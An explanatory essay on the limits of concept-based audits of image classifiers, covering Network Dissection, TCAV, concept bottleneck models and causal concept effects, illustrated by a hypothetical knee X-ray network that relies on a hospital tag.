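# Can audits built on human-labelled concepts find all of a neural network's biases?

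## What a concept audit is and where its list of concepts comes from

A neural network that classifies images turns an array of pixels into a label. Nobody writes its rules; instead, training adjusts millions of numbers until the network labels the training images correctly. The resulting rules may be sensible, or they may rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in those images. Auditing a network means finding out which. In a concept audit, the auditor takes a fixed list of labelled concepts that people already use, such as "sky", "stripes" or "bone spur", and measures how strongly the network's internal activity or output is tied to each one. The audit can report only what is on the list, so it matters who drew up the list and for what purpose.

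### A classifier that reads the hospital tag

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine learning engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. A hospital is about to deploy the network, but the engineer does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

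The tag is a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. It can't be identified as spurious from the pixels alone. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this judgement takes domain expertise, here the knowledge that a tag has no bearing on a knee. The network's reliance on the tag is a bias, a term that here covers any reliance on a feature that should not decide the output, whether or not the feature concerns a group of people.

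The engineer is hypothetical, but the conditions for her problem exist in real hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which of three hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. The network learned to detect the metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. In one of the three systems, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% in the other two. A network that recognises the hospital system can therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

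A concept is a property of an input that people can name, such as an object, a part, a texture or a colour. "Hospital tag" and "bone spur" are both concepts. To test a network for either, the auditor needs images on which somebody has marked where it occurs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) call such a collection a probe dataset in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, and note that it is typically not the network's training data. The auditor runs the trained network on the probe dataset and looks for a relation between the network's activity and the concept labels. Two procedures for this have become standard.

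### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to label each unit of an image network with a word. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. It applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the unit responds at each place.

The procedure begins by running the network on every image in the probe dataset and collecting the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$ for each image $x$. Next comes a threshold $T_k$ for each unit, set so that only 0.5% of the unit's activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it. The auditor then enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and keeps the region where the response reaches the threshold. Call this region $M_k(x)$. The labels supply a second region, $L_c(x)$, containing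 the pixels that belong to concept $c$. The score of the unit for the concept is the intersection over union of the two regions across the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the unit responds strongly on exactly the pixels labelled with the concept, such as "sky". The sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as $c$, because some images have no labels for certain categories, such as textures or parts. The auditor scores the unit against every concept and names it after the best match, provided that score exceeds 0.04.

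That cut-off is low. Two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues answer that other cut-offs change how many units receive a label but not how the networks rank. This is a fair defence for their purpose of comparing how interpretable different networks are, but it is less reassuring to somebody who wants to know what one particular unit responds to.

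Bau and colleagues tested how well automatic labels described the units of a network trained to recognise places. They showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak first-layer result to the list of concepts, whose colours and textures could match good interpretations for only a minority of the units there. One unit in a middle layer received the label "crosswalk", though people had described it with the phrase "horizontal lines". The two descriptions are close enough for counting interpretable units, but an auditor would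 want to know which is right, because a network that detects crosswalks will make mistakes on different pictures from one that detects horizontal lines.

The calculation also leaves out the network's output. A unit labelled "sky" responds where there is sky, but it may not affect any classification.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that measures how a class score responds to a concept. It needs only a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images, with no outlines drawn around objects.

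Suppose the engineer suspects the tag. She collects X-rays with and without the tag, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in some layer $l$. Each image gives a list of $m$ numbers, which is a point in $m$-dimensional space. She then fits a linear classifier, a flat boundary, to separate the tagged points from the rest. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the tagged side, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.

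Now she takes an X-ray $x$ from the class $k$, "severe arthritis", and computes how the score of that class changes when the activations move a very small step along the vector. With $f_l(x)$ for the activations and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the score of class $k$, this is the directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the images in the class for which the value is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of those images, $n_k$ for their number, and a bracket that equals 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise, the score is:

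$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\right]$$

If the engineer gets 0.9, then a step towards "tag" raises the score for severe arthritis in 90% of the severe cases. The fraction depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a weak effect counts as much as a strong one.

A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of images, even two random ones, and a meaningless vector can still produce a high score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In their experiments, the test ruled out a high score for "dotted" on the class "zebra" but kept the one for "striped".

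When the auditor tests the right concept, the procedure can expose real biases. Kim and colleagues applied it to two widely used image networks and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had "female" as a class label.

An auditor using TCAV can test concepts that are not in an existing database. For example, thirty pictures from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". The list of concepts is open in principle, but someone has to think of each one. Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on biases they had planted, and they advise that the auditor needs to know the spurious concept ahead of time. Kim and colleagues also concede, more generally, that an interpretation may fail to explain some aspects of the network's internal state and "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

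### Networks built around a list

Network Dissection and TCAV examine a network after training. The alternative is to build the list of concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train networks of the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to a value for each of $k$ listed concepts and $f$ computes the final prediction from those values alone. Their knee X-ray model predicts ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and grades the arthritis from these. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the grade changes. A hospital tag can still influence the grade through the ten variables, because the model can encode extra information from the data in its concept values. Sinha and Zhang (2025) call this concept leakage in *A Comprehensive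 Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. Koh and colleagues warn that if the validation images are skewed in the same way as the training images, a model that has learned spurious correlations can still predict the concepts accurately. The knee model's value for bone spurs could therefore depend partly on the tag and still look accurate in validation.

### Broden, and lists that existed already

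Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, for Network Dissection by merging five existing image collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe Broden as the most commonly used probe dataset. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program labelled each pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

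| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | generated by program | 59,250 |

The stated total is 1,197 concepts. The counts by category add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category.

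Every class in the merged dataset had to correspond to an English word. The compilers joined synonyms, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". A pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part thus becomes "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". The compilers also dropped labels with fewer than 10 sample images.

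These rules are reasonable for a dictionary of visual words, but they leave out concepts that an audit may need. A network might respond to whatever is in the top left corner of a picture, where a tag could well be, but Broden has no label for that because its compilers deliberately removed position. The rules also exclude rare objects, however much a network depends on them.

The list of concepts does not depend on the network being audited. Bau and colleagues applied the same list to networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, colourise grey pictures, or predict the sound that goes with a video frame, and to one with random weights. They kept it fixed because scores are comparable across networks only if the list stays the same. But the list reflects what five earlier projects had labelled for their own purposes. Ramaswamy and colleagues find that, in general, the choice of probe dataset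 is "almost entirely dictated by which datasets have concept labels". They also find that changing the probe dataset changes the explanation of the same network.

Bau and colleagues wrote that Network Dissection works only as well as the underlying dataset. In a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) state that a unit matching a human-understandable concept absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability". A unit may therefore score low because it responds to a jumble that no word would fit, or because it responds cleanly to something that nobody put on the list. The score alone cannot separate the two cases, and the second is the one that matters to an auditor looking for hidden biases. In both papers, the researchers promise a larger Broden.

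Medical lists have a similar origin. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, whose 13 concept labels come from radiologists' reports and include fractures, support devices and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Radiologists have good reason to report an enlarged heart but little reason to mention the hospital's own tag. The ten knee variables of Koh and colleagues are the ones radiologists use to assign the grade. Such lists lean towards features that *should* decide the answer, because experts recorded them for that reason. An audit for bias needs features that should not decide the answer, and existing records will often lack them.

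### BAGEL, a recent audit of the same kind

Researchers still build audits on fixed lists of concepts. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) presents BAGEL, a tool that displays an image classifier's biases as a graph linking classes to concepts. BAGEL computes two numbers for each class and concept. The first is the share of the class's images that contain the concept. The second is the average probability, across the class's images, that the concept is present, as estimated by a simple classifier from the activations of one layer. A link is green if both numbers reach a threshold (0.5 by default), blue if only the first does, and red if only the second does. For one network trained to tell kit foxes from red foxes, the graph had red links to "brown" and "forest", which Chorna and colleagues read as a possible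 sign of spurious correlations.

They tested BAGEL on five datasets. Two of them, MonuMAI (monuments in four architectural styles) and Derm7pt (skin lesions labelled with seven dermatological concepts), have concept labels made for the purpose. For the other three, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase, to determine whether each listed concept was present. This avoids annotating the images by hand, but someone still has to supply the phrases.

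Chorna and colleagues measure success by taking the five concepts most skewed towards a class in the dataset and counting how many the audit recovers. Those five come from the same list as the audit's answers, so missing a bias outside the list cannot lower the score. One test set contains cats and dogs with a deliberate colour bias, the dogs white and the cats black, yet its published list has ten entries, such as "whiskered" and "floppy-eared", and no colour. (The published lists may be incomplete, since the graphs for the foxes and for a set of huskies and wolves contain concepts that the lists do not.) Averaged over eight networks, the better of two versions of BAGEL recovered 80% of the skewed concepts on this set and TCAV 90%. If the list really had no colour in it, neither figure shows whether the audits could find the colour bias. Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that a model may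 have biases beyond those of the dataset, and that finding a concept in the activations does not prove that the classifier uses it.

### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a feature that the model uses but the audit cannot report. It can arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

A *missing label* is a gap in which the feature occurs in the probe dataset but nobody labelled it. Suppose the engineer audits her network with knee X-rays that do carry hospital tags but are labelled only with the ten clinical variables. A unit that detects the tag will respond to it, and anybody who looked at the images that excite this unit most would probably notice, but the audit has no label for the tag and so cannot report it. Zech and colleagues found such a case. At one hospital, a network separated emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without a single error, and the researchers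 discovered only by looking through the images that the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive printed text. Once somebody has noticed a feature like this, labelling it closes the gap.

With a *missing example*, the feature does not occur in the probe dataset. If the engineer ran Network Dissection on her knee classifier with Broden, the photographs of rooms, streets and animals would include no tagged X-rays, so she would need new images rather than more labels. The 0.5% threshold can also cause the audit to give a unit a misleading name instead of leaving it unnamed. Because $T_k$ is relative to the unit's own activations on the probe dataset, almost every unit has a strongest 0.5%, even when the thing it responds to in practice never appears. On photographs of streets, a tag detector might respond most strongly to shop signs, and if that region overlaps "signboard"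 by enough to pass 0.04, the unit gets that name.

The hardest gap to close is a *missing word*, where people cannot see the feature or have no name for it. The network of Zech and colleagues used more than the metal token to identify a hospital. They divided each image into 49 regions and found, in a sample of 100 X-rays from one hospital system, that on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty. Most of those regions cannot have contained the token. They suggest that the network used subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process or compress their images, but they could not say which. Adebayo and colleagues give a slight blur in the background as an example of a non-visible signal. Blur has a name, but a person looking at the picture may never think to use it. TCAV partly addresses this problem because it defines a concept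 by examples, so an auditor could sort X-rays by hospital without knowing what those from one hospital have in common. But she would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered, and even with a high score she could not point to the feature in the image.

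## Why an audit can name a correlated concept instead of the one the model uses

If a model uses a feature that is missing from the concept set, the audit may attribute that feature's effect to a listed concept that often appears with it. Things in real images tend to occur together, such as cars with roads, or a hospital's tag with the kind of patient that hospital treats. Statisticians know this error, the correlation-explanation problem, as omitted-variable bias. A regression that leaves out a cause assigns its effect to the included variables that correlate with it.

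### The arithmetic of a missing concept

Suppose that a model's score $s$ depends on a listed concept $c$ and an unlisted feature $u$:

$$s = a + b_c\,c + b_u\,u$$

The auditor wants to know $b_c$ and $b_u$, the amounts by which each feature raises the score. She has labels for $c$ only, so she fits a straight line to the score as a function of $c$. The slope of that line is the covariance of $s$ and $c$ divided by the variance of $c$. Substituting the model for $s$ gives

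$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,c)}{\text{Var}(c)} = b_c + b_u\,\frac{\text{Cov}(c,u)}{\text{Var}(c)}$$

The last term is the error. It is zero if the model ignores $u$, or if $c$ and $u$ are uncorrelated in the probe dataset. Collecting more images of the same kind does not remove it, because the ratio depends on how often the two features occur together.

Take the engineer with the knee X-rays. Suppose her network outputs 1, for severe arthritis, exactly when the X-ray carries the hospital tag, so that $b_u = 1$ and $b_c = 0$. Half of the X-rays in her probe dataset have the tag. The hospital that uses it treats advanced cases, so 80% of the tagged X-rays show a bone spur, compared with 20% of the others. She has labels for bone spurs but none for tags. Out of 100 X-rays:

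| | Bone spur | No bone spur |
|---|---|---|
| Tag (network outputs 1) | 40 | 10 |
| No tag (network outputs 0) | 10 | 40 |

Bone spurs occur in half of the X-rays, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Spur and tag occur together in 40%, so their covariance is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The slope is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. The fitted line predicts 0.8 for an X-ray with a spur and 0.2 for one without, and after rounding it matches the network on 80 of 100 X-rays. The engineer would conclude that the network relies mostly on bone spurs, but adding or erasing a spur without changing the tag would not change any output.

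Because bone spurs are a good reason to diagnose arthritis, this error hides the bias and also reassures the engineer about a network that doesn't use the bone at all. If instead the tagged hospital treated mostly women and the concept set contained the patient's sex, the same calculation would produce evidence of sex bias in a network that doesn't use sex.

Now suppose she audits the same network on X-rays in which spurs are as common with the tag as without it. The covariance is zero, so the slope is zero too. The report is now right about bone spurs, but it misses the tag, which still decides every output but isn't on her list. The omission can also hide a real effect of bone spurs. If $b_c = 0.3$ and $b_u = -0.5$, the slope on the original X-rays is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.

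Few networks are this simple, but the problem does not depend on the straight line. Whatever the network computes, the slope for a concept that is either present or absent equals the average score of images with the concept minus the average score of images without it. Any audit that compares such averages has the same weakness.

### Models that the same examples cannot tell apart

An auditor can see a hint that something is missing in the table, because the line gets 20 X-rays wrong, but would see no such hint if the feature never occurred in the probe dataset.

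An audit of this kind is calculated from the numbers a network produces on a set of examples, which include its outputs and perhaps its activations and gradients. If two networks produce the same numbers on every example, the audit must return the same report for both. We can easily construct such a pair by taking an unbiased knee network and adding a unit that responds only to hospital tags and connects strongly to the output for severe arthritis. The unit stays at zero on X-rays without a tag, so the two networks behave identically until a tag appears and the modified one changes its diagnosis. If no example has a tag, both networks get the same clean report, and a better score or a stricter significance test calculated from the same numbers can't distinguish them.

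This argument proves that such a bias can exist but doesn't establish how common such biases are. It also applies only to audits that rely on examples. An auditor who inspected the weights, or who noticed a unit that stayed at zero throughout the audit, would have a reason to look further.

A variant of the argument holds even when both features have labels. If every probe image with a spur also has a tag and every image without a spur has none, then a network that uses tags and one that uses spurs give the same outputs for these images. The labels for tags and spurs would also be identical, so no regression could separate their effects. The auditor needs X-rays that have one feature without the other. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) states the general rule that observational data cannot determine a non-identifiable causal effect without additional information and assumptions.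 Auditors are better placed than epidemiologists because they can run new images through the network.

### Concept vectors that contain more than their name

An audit that uses TCAV can also name a correlated concept. TCAV does not regress the output on a label, but correlation can affect the audit earlier, when the auditor fits the concept activation vector.

Suppose the engineer fits a vector for "bone spur" from X-rays with and without spurs. If the layer encodes spurs and tags separately, the fit can isolate the spur direction, and the network's output will not change along it, which correctly shows that the network does not use spurs. But a network that does not use spurs may discard them before this layer. If only the tag is left, the best the linear classifier can do is sort the X-rays by tag, which puts 80% of them on the correct side. The engineer then has a vector named "bone spur"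 that points towards "tag", and a TCAV score of 1 if the output rises with the tag. She would not notice the error from the classifier's accuracy, because 80% is within the usual range of 80–95% given in Nicolson's 2024 Oxford thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. Repeating the fit would not help either, since the vector would point the same way each time.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) report a similar result in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Of the horizontal bars, 90% were red and the rest green, while the vertical bars had the reverse proportions. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction when the researchers recoloured a bar. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, which the researchers said was probably due to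 the correlation between colour and class. When they retrained the network with balanced colours, the score was zero. Anyone who took the original score to mean that colour decided the prediction would have been wrong. However, the experiment does not prove that the vector had picked up orientation instead, because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, so even a tiny effect of colour could produce a score of 1.0.

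Nicolson studies the vectors themselves. He calls the vector for one concept entangled with a second concept if images that contain the second concept lie further along the vector than images that do not. With $v_1$ for the vector, and $a_2^+$ and $a_2^-$ for the activations of images with and without the second concept, the condition is

$$a_2^+ \cdot v_1 > a_2^- \cdot v_1$$

for all such pairs of images. To test what entanglement does, he generated pictures of small coloured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In another version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" now pointed in somewhat similar directions, and "red" had a high score as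 well.

Nicolson considers this score misleading. The test set had 5,000 images, 2,374 of them with striped triangles, and the network classified all 2,374 correctly, so it is unlikely to need red. It could still use red as an extra cue. In those pictures a red shape is always a triangle, so the network could raise its class score when red is present without making mistakes. Testing for this would require pictures of red squares or circles, which that version of the dataset lacks.

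His second case uses real images. He trained a network to classify skin lesions as melanoma or benign and fitted vectors for clinical concepts from Derm7pt, the collection of labelled lesions that Chorna and colleagues also used. Irregular and atypical structures had high TCAV scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. But the vector for "regular vascular structures", which should be unlike the one for "irregular vascular structures", resembled that vector and no other among the ten clinical concepts. Their cosine similarity was 0.11 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Nicolson suspects this happened because he had fitted both vectors against lesions in which experts had marked vascular structures as absent, so both may stand for something like "visible blood vessels". When he used random images for comparison,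 the resemblance disappeared, but the classifiers for the medical concepts were then right only 50–65% of the time. He concludes that the scores cannot be interpreted, though without the check on the vectors they would have passed as evidence that the network reasons like a doctor.

Even the choice of layer can change an audit's result. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the paper version of this part of the thesis, reports that in a network tested on coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The linear classifiers recognised the shapes well in both layers, but the vectors labelled "cross" apparently represented different aspects of the concept.

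### Bottleneck models that learn the wrong cue

In a concept bottleneck model, the value for "bone spur" may depend on something other than the bone. If it does, the explanation is already wrong before the model uses that value to make its final prediction.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained a concept model on bird photographs labelled with attributes such as the colour, length and shape of the bill, then edited the bill out of a picture. The model still predicted all three bill attributes with high confidence. It still predicted two of them with high confidence after the researchers removed the whole head.

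To find out how much correlation it takes, they generated images of three-dimensional shapes and controlled how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). They then tested the models on images in which the two shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower one with less training data. At a correlation of 1, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It had learned the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict both. But when cubes and spheres always occurred together, the model learned neither properly (66.1% and 78.4% accuracy).

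Koh and colleagues' warning about skewed validation images held here, because an ordinary test set did not reveal the fault. Heidemann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy separately on images that contain only one of the two concepts. On the bird photographs, accuracy on such images was lower for strongly correlated pairs. Giving these images more weight in training also helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. Both remedies require at least a few images that contain only one of the concepts, and nobody can select those images unless both concepts are on the list of labels.

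*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept predictors rely on the relevant part of the image. A concept such as "tail colour" has a local region, the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine it. Blacking out that region should change the prediction a lot, while blacking out an unrelated concept's region should barely change it. On the bird photographs, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant region and 0.107 for irrelevant ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the gap was wider (0.144 against 0.095), but blacking out the object itself still hardly changed the prediction.

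If a model infers the colour of a bird's tail from its body, an auditor who reads "red tail" as the reason for a classification is reading a guess based on the rest of the bird. One could defend the inference, because a bird's tail often matches its body and the model's predictions are accurate.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts make such shortcuts possible. Let a model predict some concepts perfectly, and let $c_j$ be another concept. Suppose there are $s$ conditions of the form "known concept $c_i$ has value $r$", each of which holds with probability at least $\beta$ and, when it holds, fixes the value of $c_j$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor of $c_j$ uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

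$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The second term bounds how often none of the conditions holds. It shrinks this fast only if the conditions are independent, because ten copies of the same known concept help no more than one. With five independent conditions that each hold half the time, and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound on the total error is about 8%. A model can therefore be right about "bone spur" more than 90% of the time without using information from the bone itself. The theorem guarantees that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

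Pixels outside a concept's region can change its predicted value even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues built a dataset of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position was independent of the shape at any other. Altering pixels outside a concept's region still shifted its predicted value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in their deepest networks. They allowed any alteration, however unnatural, so these figures reflect how fragile the predictors are more than what they use on ordinary images. More varied training data helped when the researchers compared ordinary images. When the training data included just half of the possible combinations of concepts, the predicted values for one concept differed by only 0.06 between images that shared its label but differed in the other concepts.

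### Changing one concept and leaving the rest alone

The direct reply to all this is to experiment. If the engineer suspects that bone spurs do not matter, she can add or remove one and see whether the output changes. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $c$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(c, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(c=0)]$$

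The ordinary condition $c=1$ selects images that already have the concept. The notation $do(c=1)$, which comes from causal inference, means adding the concept to an image and changing nothing else. In the worked example, the model's average output differs by 0.6 between images with and without the bone spur, but the causal concept effect is 0, so adding the bone spur doesn't change the average output.

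When the researchers made the images, they could calculate the effect exactly by producing each image with and without the concept. For photographs, they estimated it by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and generates an image from one. They gave the network the concept label as an extra input. It can then generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, or encode a real image and regenerate it with the concept flipped. The table compares the estimates for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in by the researchers. The percentages are the share of images in each class that have the concept.

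| Images | True effect | Generated pairs | Flipped real images | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% red | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% with object | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Rooms, 95% and 5% with object | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |

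The first row shows omitted-variable bias in a trained network. For a network that judges only by orientation and makes no errors, the formula predicts a difference of 0.2, and Goyal and colleagues measured 0.21. Estimates from the generated pairs are close to the true effect in every row. Flipping real images is less accurate, and in the third row it misses nearly all of a substantial effect. An auditor who relied on it there would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the concept.

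Changing nothing else is difficult because it means holding fixed even the features that nobody has listed. A generator learns from data with the same correlations, and Goyal and colleagues warn that one used to add a bicycle may also add a car. A generator trained on the engineer's X-rays might likewise add a tag whenever it draws a bone spur. The network would react to the tag, and the experiment would again wrongly attribute the effect to the spur. Goyal and colleagues propose checking that the class label itself has a large effect and that a meaningless dummy concept has almost none. Their generator for coloured digits passed both checks, but passing doesn't prove an estimate correct, and they concede that no statistical test can rule out hidden confounding.

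*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) presents a generator whose training includes an adjustable weight. Changing the weight changes the images that the generator predicts for an intervention, while the fit to the observed images stays nearly the same. A generator that reproduces the data well may therefore still be wrong about what adding a bone spur would do. On chest X-rays, the method's images were closer on average to unconfounded ones than those of competing methods, but finding the full range of effects that fit a given dataset remains an open problem. It is therefore safer for an audit to try several generators that fit equally well and to distrust an effect that only some of them produce. Editing an image by hand avoids the generator but requires someone who can draw a convincing bone spur.

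A different repair works on the labels. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, consider a hidden factor $u$ that affects both the image and the annotator's judgement of a concept. In one of their bird photographs, the light and reflections led an annotator to mark a pelagic cormorant as certainly green-backed, though the average rating for the species is 0.12 out of 1. They write the annotated concept as a part that depends on the class $y$, a part that depends on $u$, and noise:

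$$c = f_1(y) + h(u) + \varepsilon$$

If $u$ is independent of $y$, averaging $c$ over all images of a class turns the last two terms into constants. The method therefore trains the concept predictor on class averages, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid y]$, instead of the individual labels. The idea comes from instrumental variables, which economists use to remove hidden influences from a regression. For the cormorant, the retrained model predicted 0.11 for the green back. Across the birds, the model's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%. In simulated data, the ordinary method's error persisted as the sample grew, as the omitted-variable formula implies, and the correction reduced it.

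The repair does not remove the hospital tag's influence. A spurious signal, by definition, predicts the label, so $u$ is not independent of $y$, and the average $\mathbb{E}[h(u) \mid y]$ differs between classes. The method also needs many classes. With 200 species, the class averages of two concepts can follow quite different patterns, but if the only classes are "severe" and "not severe", every averaged concept takes just two values and is a rescaled copy of the diagnosis, so the ten knee variables would be impossible to tell apart.

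Even a perfect intervention can only test a concept that somebody has proposed. Suppose the engineer tests all ten clinical variables, one at a time, and finds no effect. Since the network's outputs do vary, she has good reason to suspect that it uses a feature outside the list. This isn't proof, because effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average, and a network that can rely on either of two variables may not react when she removes one. Even if her suspicion is right, these tests can't show her that the feature is the tag, because nobody has proposed it.

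Finding a candidate is a separate task. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko and Okanović (2026) address a similar problem in medicine, where records often omit things that influenced a doctor's decision. They use a formal procedure to match pairs of patients and ask an expert who makes such decisions to compare them, hoping to identify the unrecorded variable that explains why the treatments differ. So far they have a proof of concept on partly simulated data, with clinical notes used in place of the doctor's knowledge. The engineer could similarly pair X-rays that agree on all ten variables but get different outputs, and compare the images herself, since she can't ask the network to explain its outputs. In the worked example, every pair that agrees on bone spurs and differs in output also differs in the tag. If no X-ray in the probe dataset had a tag, there would be no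 such pair.

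## What happens when the concept database is changed

If an audit can attribute the effect of one concept to another, its result should change when the auditor swaps the concept database but keeps the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried this with a ResNet18, a small image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it once with ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 images, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. The change was modest, since both collections belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

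### One network, two databases

The simplest of the audits was a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from each image's concept labels. A penalty pushes most of the coefficients to zero, which leaves a short explanation. The table lists the concepts with the largest coefficients for three of the scenes.

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
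| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The link between dogs and corn fields in the Pascal column may come from the database rather than the network, since dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. A reader who saw only that column might suspect that the network uses dogs to recognise corn fields. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to show a person or an animal asleep on the bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. If a database has few ice rinks, or no label for them, the regression has to fit hockey arenas using other concepts that distinguish them.

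Network Dissection, which names a unit after the labelled region it overlaps best, also depended on the database. In the network's penultimate layer, 123 units passed the cut-off of 0.04 with both databases. Ramaswamy and colleagues' main text reports that 60 of these received very different labels, while their supplement gives 69. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another was labelled "tent" with a score of 0.042 and "bus" with 0.279. The two counts may differ because deciding which labels are very different is partly a matter of judgement. The list of 69 includes two units labelled "car" with one database and "bus" with the other, a difference that might not matter much to an auditor. Even by the lower count, nearly half of the 123 units received very different labels when the database changed.

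A unit can respond to more than one thing, so both names might be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each of the 69 units for both of its labels on the same database. Both scores passed the cut-off for only 7 units. However, the check is limited because the two databases use different words. ADE20k's label for a bus is "autobus", and every unit on the list with the Pascal label "bus" scores zero for "bus" on ADE20k. A unit that responded to both cars and buses could therefore fail the test because of the vocabulary.

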